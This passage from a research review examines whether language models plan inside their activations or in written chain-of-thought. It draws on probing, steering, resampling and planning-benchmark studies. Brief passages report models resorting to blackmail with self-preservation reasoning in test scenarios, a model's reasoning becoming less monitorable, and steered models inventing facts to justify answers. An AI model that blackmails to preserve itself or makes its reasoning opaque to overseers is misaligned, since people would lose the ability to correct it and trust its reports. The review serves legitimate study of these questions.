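Fixed filler adds no layers, so it lets the model do more work in parallel but hardly any more steps in sequence. Brauer and colleagues' readouts of DeepSeek V3's activations are consistent with this. The first atomic number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared only in the last layers just before the answer. In the equations task, the intermediate results appeared in the same layer order with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. Filler may therefore help a model use its layers more fully without allowing a much longer plan.

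Another explanation is that filler merely signals a harder question or prompts the model to answer differently. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports evidence for this. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when its tokens could not draw on the question, so the model can't have been working on the question at those tokens. Using lists of animals or colours as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy to nearly zero because the model wrote long answers instead of its usual short ones.

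However, a signal can't explain all of Brauer and colleagues' results. Filler before the question did not help on their tasks, although a signal could have worked there too. They also copied the activations at the filler tokens from one question into the model's run on another question with a different fact. The answer implied by the copied activations typically rose from the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The filler positions must therefore have held information about the particular question.

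Kimi K2.5 has had reasoning training, unlike Kimi K2. Without filler, K2.5 did better than K2 on both tasks, as we would expect if this training had improved the computation a model does without writing it out. But filler helped both models by about the same amount. The models may also differ in other ways, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning changes what a model computes internally while it reasons in writing.

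*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested the effect of reinforcement learning more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication and nested arithmetic, with filler in place of written reasoning and a reward based only on the answers. The model improved at the arithmetic itself and developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits in multiplication, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering without it. The experiment covered only one model and two kinds of arithmetic. Still, the model apparently did not learn to use the extra positions for hidden computation, even though the reward encouraged this.

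## Whether written reasoning carries the plan or reports one already made

The limits on a single forward pass show how much a model could plan without writing, but not whether it plans that way when it is free to write. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop begins with "Change the function, then the checkout, then the test." It could produce this same text either by working out the order as it writes or by reporting three edits that its activations already represented when it finished reading the request.

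Reading the text more closely doesn't help much in identifying which reasoning steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe a long solution to a geometry problem in which the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checks, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. When the researchers asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered from the text alone, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

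### Decisions that a probe can read before the first word

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the activations of reasoning-trained models contain some information about how long the models will reason before the reasoning begins. They trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation at the marker that opens the thinking block, using mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They tested QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and across a range of sizes the predicted and actual numbers correlated at over 0.8.

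They then subtracted the average activation for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. Steering against this direction shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Steering along it raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points on AIME 2024, but by less than one point on MATH500. Steering seems to work by changing how likely the model is to write the marker that closes the thinking block.

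So the models estimate how hard a problem looks, and the estimate affects how long they write. This is closer to setting a length than to planning a solution, just as a student can see that an exam question will take a page without knowing how to solve it. The probe may also mostly detect that a problem is hard. That would explain why Xu and colleagues could not reliably predict reasoning length on Cycle, where the length depends on a path the model has not yet traced.

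An early decision about what to do would be better evidence of planning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for one in two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether a request called for a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 (0.5 is chance) for both models on two benchmarks. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time.

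The researchers also steered the models with the average difference between the two kinds of case. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100, which reads like a justification for a decision that the reasoning did not produce.

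However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so they influenced every sentence of its reasoning as well as its initial decision. The strongest steering reversed 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on, but only 18% to 29% with thinking off. If the model had fixed its decision before reasoning, the decision should not have been so much easier to change with thinking on. The probe could also predict the decision before the model has made it, by detecting from the prompt whether any of the tools suits the request.

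Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read the answer itself. They gave five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question, and probed the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning either with three dots or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. These are the averages over the five models:

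| Task | AUC of the early probe | Accuracy gained by writing, in points | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7% | 68% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24% | 36% |
| Does this ordering follow from the clues? | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6% | 32% |

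On the questions about behaviour and anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly and writing hardly helped, so the reasoning mostly reported an answer the model already had. On the ordering puzzles, the probe was much weaker and writing helped more, but removing the reasoning still rarely changed the answers. The models could apparently often work out an ordering when they had to answer, even though the probe could not predict it beforehand. A model that can answer at once has therefore not necessarily decided on its answer in advance.

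Steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same size. Some of the steered models invented facts to support the wrong answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can reach its answer without relying on the written reasoning. But they too steered at every token, including those in the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly.

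### What happens when one sentence changes

To find out whether the text does any work, researchers can change a sentence and see whether the outcome changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this by resampling. For each sentence S in a solution, they had the model continue 100 times from just before S and 100 times from just after it. From the continuations that started before S, they kept only those whose next sentence meant something different. They then computed

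importance of S = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Comparing the two sets of continuations tests whether a sentence only reports an earlier decision. The activations before S are the same in both sets, so a model that had already decided on an answer would reach it whichever sentence it wrote next. If the answers differ between the sets, the answer was not yet fixed, and the choice of sentence helped determine it.

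Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered earlier work affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or calculated.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, which gave 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence of its reasoning to the twelfth, then rose sharply in the thirteenth, where it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The conversion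 gave 419,430 and then 19 digits, which conflicted with 20. The model checked its arithmetic and found that it had counted the leading zero.

If the researchers had made the model answer straight after the thirteenth sentence, they would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Testing sentences this way makes calculations look most important. The sentence about converting the number seems to have worked as a plan, since it determined which calculation the model did next, and the model then needed dozens more sentences to carry it out.

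The sample is only 20 solutions, and the researchers chose problems at the edge of the model's ability, where the text can most affect the answer. Resampling also can't rule out short-range planning. The model may have chosen the decimal conversion in its activations just before it wrote the sentence, or while it wrote the first few words.

Du and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale. They sampled ten answers to each of 180 mathematics questions from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking off. They also tested the smallest model with thinking on, using fewer questions. They generated 50 continuations from each step and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, and fewer were with thinking on.

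In the thinking model's correct answers, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps most often consequential. This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues about uncertainty but not about calculation. The difference may arise because Du and colleagues treated whole paragraphs as steps, and a paragraph can contain both a plan and the calculation that follows from it. Their models are newer but smaller than the one in *Thought Anchors*, so their results don't show whether planning sentences matter as much in stronger models.

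Few steps are consequential by this measure, but the model may still need the others. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression part by part. It may need every part, but if it is certain to write them all, no single step changes its chance of success. Similarly, an agent that always lists the three files before a repair would show no benefit from the list under this measure, however much it relied on the list.

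Editing written reasoning by hand has a similar problem, because a model may repeat a step that researchers remove. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with selecting among the model's own continuations. It also reports that in scenarios where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision, although they seem to state the motive.

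A chain of thought can also carry the plan for a while and then continue after the answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer at the end of each reasoning step. The model typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer suddenly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer stabilized shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance.

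### Questions that need one step and questions that need several

These results conflict less if the role of the written reasoning depends on the question. A model that can answer at once may decide early and then write a justification, but it may depend on the text for intermediate results when it has to combine several steps.

Much of the evidence fits the view that written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. Probes could predict early whether a model would call a tool, a choice that usually takes one comparison between the request and the available tools. Xu and colleagues found early signals of the answer to general-knowledge questions but not to Parity. In Du and colleagues' experiments, answers to the hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step. Answers to easier problems did less often.

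Du and colleagues also varied how much the model had to work out while keeping the question the same. They asked the smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking on, to judge 100 stories about whether someone had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained a consequential step.

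Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty more directly. They took correct answers with several written steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on each benchmark in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) |
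|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The two instruction-tuned models followed errors more often on harder benchmarks. The kind of error doesn't explain this, because when Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into a hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed them 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Some of the difference between benchmarks comes from the automatic labels, which overcounted followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample that people checked, the rates were 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, so the trend is smaller but still there.

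But difficulty differs from the number of steps, and several results don't fit a distinction based on steps. GSM8K problems usually take several steps, yet Gemma recovered from nearly every error. It may have solved these problems internally, or it may have redone one simple calculation correctly as it continued to write. Recovering from an error shows that the model didn't rely on the sentence containing it, but the model may still have needed the rest of the text.

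The opposite happened on questions of fact. Among 29 MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors in its reasoning least often in high-school psychology, at 7.5%, and most often in Global Facts, at 53.7%. Recalling a fact hardly requires combining steps, but a model that doesn't know the fact has little basis for rejecting a confidently worded false statement in its own reasoning. The model's certainty therefore seems to predict its dependence on the text better than the number of steps the question needs.

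The questions about anachronisms are another exception, because wrong reasoning changed 68% of the answers even though Cox and colleagues' probe could read them almost perfectly beforehand. An early answer can evidently be quite easy to override, at least when the whole chain of reasoning argues against it. On the ordering puzzles, Gemma 2 9B had the most readable early answer of the five models, with an AUC of 0.878, although it gained the most from writing out its reasoning (24 points) and so should have had the least readable one.

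R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fits the pattern least well. It was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks but followed fewer errors on two of them, and it followed more errors on GSM8K than on MMLU although it found GSM8K harder. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking learned in reasoning training. A simpler explanation may be that they inserted the errors into the steps after the thinking block, so if the model could still draw on that block, it already had a correct solution written out there.

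### Whether more reinforcement learning shifts the balance

If long-horizon reinforcement learning deepened planning in the activations, probes should detect decisions earlier in the reasoning as training progresses, and changing the written reasoning should affect those decisions less. Most of the available studies instead compare different finished models or two modes of the same model.

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. On every task except anachronisms, their probes were considerably worse at predicting its answer in advance than they were with the instruction-tuned models, and steering had almost no effect on any task. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on what it writes. However, GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters.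 Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique, so the failure to steer it may be weak evidence about the effect of its training. They did probe it and could predict its tool choices before it began to reason, but these early predictions agreed less with the later ones than in their other two models.

Du and colleagues' comparison of modes seems to point the other way. With thinking on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking ensures "more problems are effectively solved before the response begins". But they measured this by letting the model write out the rest of its solution. A model that reliably finds answers by writing would do well from the first step even if its activations contained no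 answer yet.

Reasoning training may make a model refer back to its written plans more. Bogdan and colleagues found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones used for planning, expressing doubt or checking. This pattern was stronger in the distilled model than in the Qwen-14B base model, and disabling those heads reduced the distilled model's accuracy more than disabling random heads did. But the distilled model learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

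The reinforcement-learning experiment by Yu and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Answers came to depend more on the written reasoning in the tasks where training helped most, though the reasoning hardly mattered in many others. Zhang and colleagues found a lower correlation between a distilled model's state before and after reasoning. Together, these results suggest that training mostly increases reliance on written reasoning where it is useful.

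A comparison across checkpoints would need to account for the model getting better. Later checkpoints may be able to answer immediately questions that once took several written steps, so early decisions would become more common on a fixed benchmark even if the model planned no further ahead on hard tasks. Researchers could avoid this by testing each checkpoint on new questions that it can't yet answer without written reasoning. If resampling a planning sentence changed the outcome less at each successive checkpoint on those questions, that would be good evidence that the plan had moved into the activations.

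OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. It depends on the reader and the writing style as well as on where the model plans, so it could fall because the model writes in shorthand or leaves out its motives, even if the model still works out each step in the text.

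## Classical planning benchmarks: standard models against reasoning models

Studies of written reasoning can show when a model settles on an answer, but few of their questions require a long plan. Classical planning problems require one, and a program can check every step. Reasoning-trained models now solve far more of these problems than standard models, which are instruction-tuned and answer without a long chain of thought.

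### Three blocks and six actions

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. A state is a list of the statements that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is true. The planner knows every relevant fact from the start, so it only has to deliberate, as *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) points out.

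In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time. Suppose that block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table, and the hand is empty |
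| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, and nothing is on y | x is on y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds x, and nothing is on y |

The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

After the second action, all three blocks are free, and a planner needs a little foresight to avoid an easy mistake. If it puts A on B at once, it achieves half of the goal, but it must take A off again before it can put B on C, and the plan grows to ten actions.

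A planner can also solve any Blocksworld problem without looking ahead, by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom, though this often wastes moves. A valid plan is therefore weak evidence that a model looked ahead. But the model usually has to give its whole plan without trying any of it out, so it can't rely on error messages as the agent in the online shop could.

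### Why researchers rename the actions

Blocksworld is a textbook example, and a model may have seen many solved problems in training. To test for recall, researchers rename the actions and relations. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". An object that was on top of another now "craves" it. The plan above now begins with "feast C from A" and "succumb C".

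Renaming the actions in Blocksworld leaves their preconditions and effects the same, so a classical planner, which ignores the meaning of names, solves both versions equally well. A language model should also cope if it works from the stated rules, but not if it recalls how block puzzles usually go. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports an extreme example of the second kind, in which a model trained to write plans produced no valid ones for renamed Blocksworld and tended to fall back on the original action names.

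Ordinary names also help a model follow the rules, so not all of the drop after renaming comes from lost recall. But confusion over names can't explain the whole drop either. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 a key for translating the renamed problems back into ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10% of them, compared with about 35% when the problems used ordinary names from the start.

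### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

PlanBench is a collection of planning tests that this group began in 2022. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose solutions take 2 to 16 actions. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues compared standard models with early versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table gives scores without a worked example in the prompt:

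| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The comparison between o1-mini and Llama is the most informative. Although o1-mini did slightly worse than Llama on the ordinary problems, it solved more than twenty times as many of the renamed ones. A better memory for block puzzles would have helped it on the ordinary problems rather than the renamed ones.

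Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so the researchers also replaced the names with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, and earlier models had solved none. How much reinforcement learning contributed is unclear because OpenAI has not published how it built o1. The researchers' best guess was that o1 is a modified GPT-4o trained with reinforcement learning on its chain of thought.

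The improvement did not extend to long plans. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. The drop is larger than an accumulation of small errors would produce. If plans in the original test averaged eight actions, a score of 97.8% implies about one mistake in 360 actions, and at that rate the model should have solved about 92% of problems requiring 30 actions. However, the larger problems also have more blocks to keep track of, and o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much it could reason.

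Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal, such as requiring both C on D and D on C. The model labelled 27 of them impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. In one case it counted the plan as a success because part of the goal had been true at some point in the plan. With random names, it labelled only 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible, and also gave that label to 11.5% of solvable problems.

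Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the ordinary problems and 111 seconds on those with random names.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models still had no general ability to plan. They tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger by adding pieces. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no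 actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles were Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled solved nearly all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks and began to fail at around eight. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Near the size at which accuracy fell to about zero, the models wrote less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, though most were well below their token limits.

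The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of its criticisms is correct. The Apple group had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted every answer as a failure. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple group has since dropped the unsolvable puzzles. But the models were already failing at three pairs, which can cross in a boat for two, so the mistake doesn't affect the main result.

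The criticism about output limits is much weaker. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so a full solution would take about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for 12, both within the limit of 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early by choice, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks the first failure typically came around move 40, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to abbreviate.

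Lawsen also notes that even a tiny error rate per token can ruin a long solution. With one error in 1,000 tokens, only about 8% of 2,550-token solutions would be perfect. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token. It then failed completely at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with random sampling. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the failures, but the model's most likely token could still occasionally be wrong.

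A more important objection is that Hanoi hardly tests planning. A fixed rule determines each move, so a longer solution requires more careful execution but no more foresight. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models evidently knew the method but could not write out hundreds of moves correctly themselves. But the method is in many textbooks, so writing the program isn't evidence of planning either. Shojaee and colleagues give much the same reason for not allowing tools.

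*The Illusion of Thinking* found real failures, but its Tower of Hanoi results are weak evidence about planning. The failure on small River Crossing puzzles is harder to dismiss, because those puzzles are solvable and have short solutions. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training, which would mean that their success on other puzzles relied partly on recall.

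### Reasoning models against classical planners

The claim that reasoning models collapse on long plans does not hold for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems are much harder than those in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

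For comparison, they ran LAMA, a standard classical planner, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had one processor core and up to 30 minutes per problem. The renamed version replaced all the names with random strings, which does not affect the planners.

| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
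| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

GPT-5 is far better at classical planning than GPT-4.1, a standard model. Corrêa and colleagues say this is likely due to GPT-5's training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models may also differ in size and data.

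Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead depends on which domains the test includes. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 of 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Spanner, which involves collecting spanners to tighten nuts, it solved all 45, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do particularly well in domains like these, where the same pattern of actions repeats. Across the other six domains, Gemini solved 156 problems, fewer than DecStar (158), LAMA (171) and Scorpion Maidu (181).

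Sokoban probably tests foresight better than most of the other domains, because some pushes can't be undone. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and LAMA solved 21. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the towers from scratch. A good part of the models' success may therefore come from finding a routine and repeating it accurately.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solves only 14 fewer problems after renaming, so recall of familiar words can't explain much of its score. It might still recognise a familiar puzzle under new names. In its reasoning, it often identified the renamed versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never those of the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, though, because it solved seven fewer problems in each group of four domains after renaming. However, *Analysis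 of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out that Google shows users only a summary of the reasoning, so Gemini may have recognised a puzzle without this appearing in the summary.

The planners still use far less compute, and they have a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test for this, since they accepted any valid plan. They also ran none of the models with thinking off, so their table doesn't show how much of the planning depended on written reasoning.

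### The same model with thinking on and off

A benchmark score measures the whole system, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer. It can show that newer systems find plans that older ones could not, but not whether a model had worked out step 50 when it wrote step 1. Running the same model on the same problems with thinking on and off at least shows what the written reasoning adds.

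Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On the smallest puzzles, it did as well or better with thinking off. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones the model failed completely in both modes. They saw the same pattern when they compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

Claude's reasoning suggests why thinking helped in the middle range of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the model usually found a correct solution early, then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found one only after several wrong attempts. The model therefore seems to have done at least part of its search in its written reasoning.

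Even with thinking off, Claude wrote out every move in its answer. Solving a small puzzle that way may require only choosing a good next move at each step.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, come closer to testing immediate answers. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of short questions about planning problems that don't require whole plans. For example, a model might have to name a useful next action or a fact that can never become true. With thinking off, the examples in the prompt showed only final answers, which encouraged the model to answer at once but did not force it to. On 800 questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with thinking off and 62.0% with thinking on.

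This average hides an uneven effect. Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a correct answer requires two separate abilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, each θ is the language model's level of one ability, each b is the level of that ability the question requires, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, a model with a 95% chance of meeting one requirement and a 20% chance of meeting the other answers correctly only 19% of the time.

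The first ability seems to be applying the rules locally, such as working out what an action would change. The second is seeing what the problem as a whole allows or requires, such as which facts are reachable and which must become true in every successful plan. Across all the models, thinking raised the first ability by 1.81 units and changed the second by −0.39. Larger models were also much better at applying the rules locally but hardly any better at seeing what the whole problem allows or requires.

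The second ability is closer to looking ahead, so this is evidence that written reasoning improves the steps of a plan more than the ability to foresee where they lead. However, one of the tasks that define the second ability was nearly impossible for every model, so improvement was hard to detect. The study also covers only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, which may plan much worse than the models that rival LAMA.

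Huang and colleagues also let Qwen3.5-27B write and run a program to explore each problem, much as Lawsen did with Hanoi. On questions about reachable facts, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because the programs misdescribed the problem or explored it incorrectly. Accuracy rose to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable facts. Lawsen's success with code may not carry over to problems without a textbook algorithm.

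### Writing more for longer plans

If models plan mainly in writing, they should write more as plans get longer. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens when the shortest plan was longer. Its token use levelled off on larger problems, possibly because of the apparent cap. The models in the Apple study also wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less as they approached the size at which they failed. This drop can't mean that they had moved the plan into their activations, because they no longer found correct solutions.

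Renaming is a cleaner comparison because it changes the words of a problem but not the length of its plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. It may have needed less writing with familiar names because it could recall a method or do more of the work within each forward pass.

A model can also write a long plan without looking far ahead. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem in which a lift carries passengers to their floors. The lift can serve passengers one at a time, so the model could have written the plan by repeating a few actions, without anticipating more than the next stop. On star graphs, the longest search by any trained model answering immediately was about eight steps.

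Huang and colleagues also looked for planning information in the activations of Qwen3.5 models. They trained probes to detect whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared them with the models' own judgments. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. On questions about what an action would change, the probes reached 88%, and in 45% of cases the probe was right where the model was wrong. So the models may represent more about a plan's next step than their answers show. But the probes were trained on this task, they judged answers the models hadn't produced, and the researchers pooled results from runs with thinking on and off.

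Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning improved a model's internal planning by asking it for only the first push in a Sokoban puzzle, without writing out any reasoning, and repeating the test at checkpoints throughout training. They would need puzzles where several first pushes are legal but only one leaves the puzzle solvable.

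## Longer agent tasks: better plans or more reliable execution

All the rules of a classical planning problem are known in advance, whereas an agent repairing software has to discover much of what it needs as it works. Agents can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. They may plan further ahead than earlier agents, or only make fewer mistakes that cause the task to fail.

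### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. In a research note, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to these results, which is equivalent to

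P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals. The agent is typically several times faster when it succeeds. The professionals are new to each task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a freelancer rather than by someone who knows the project.

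| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The first four figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting mistake and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

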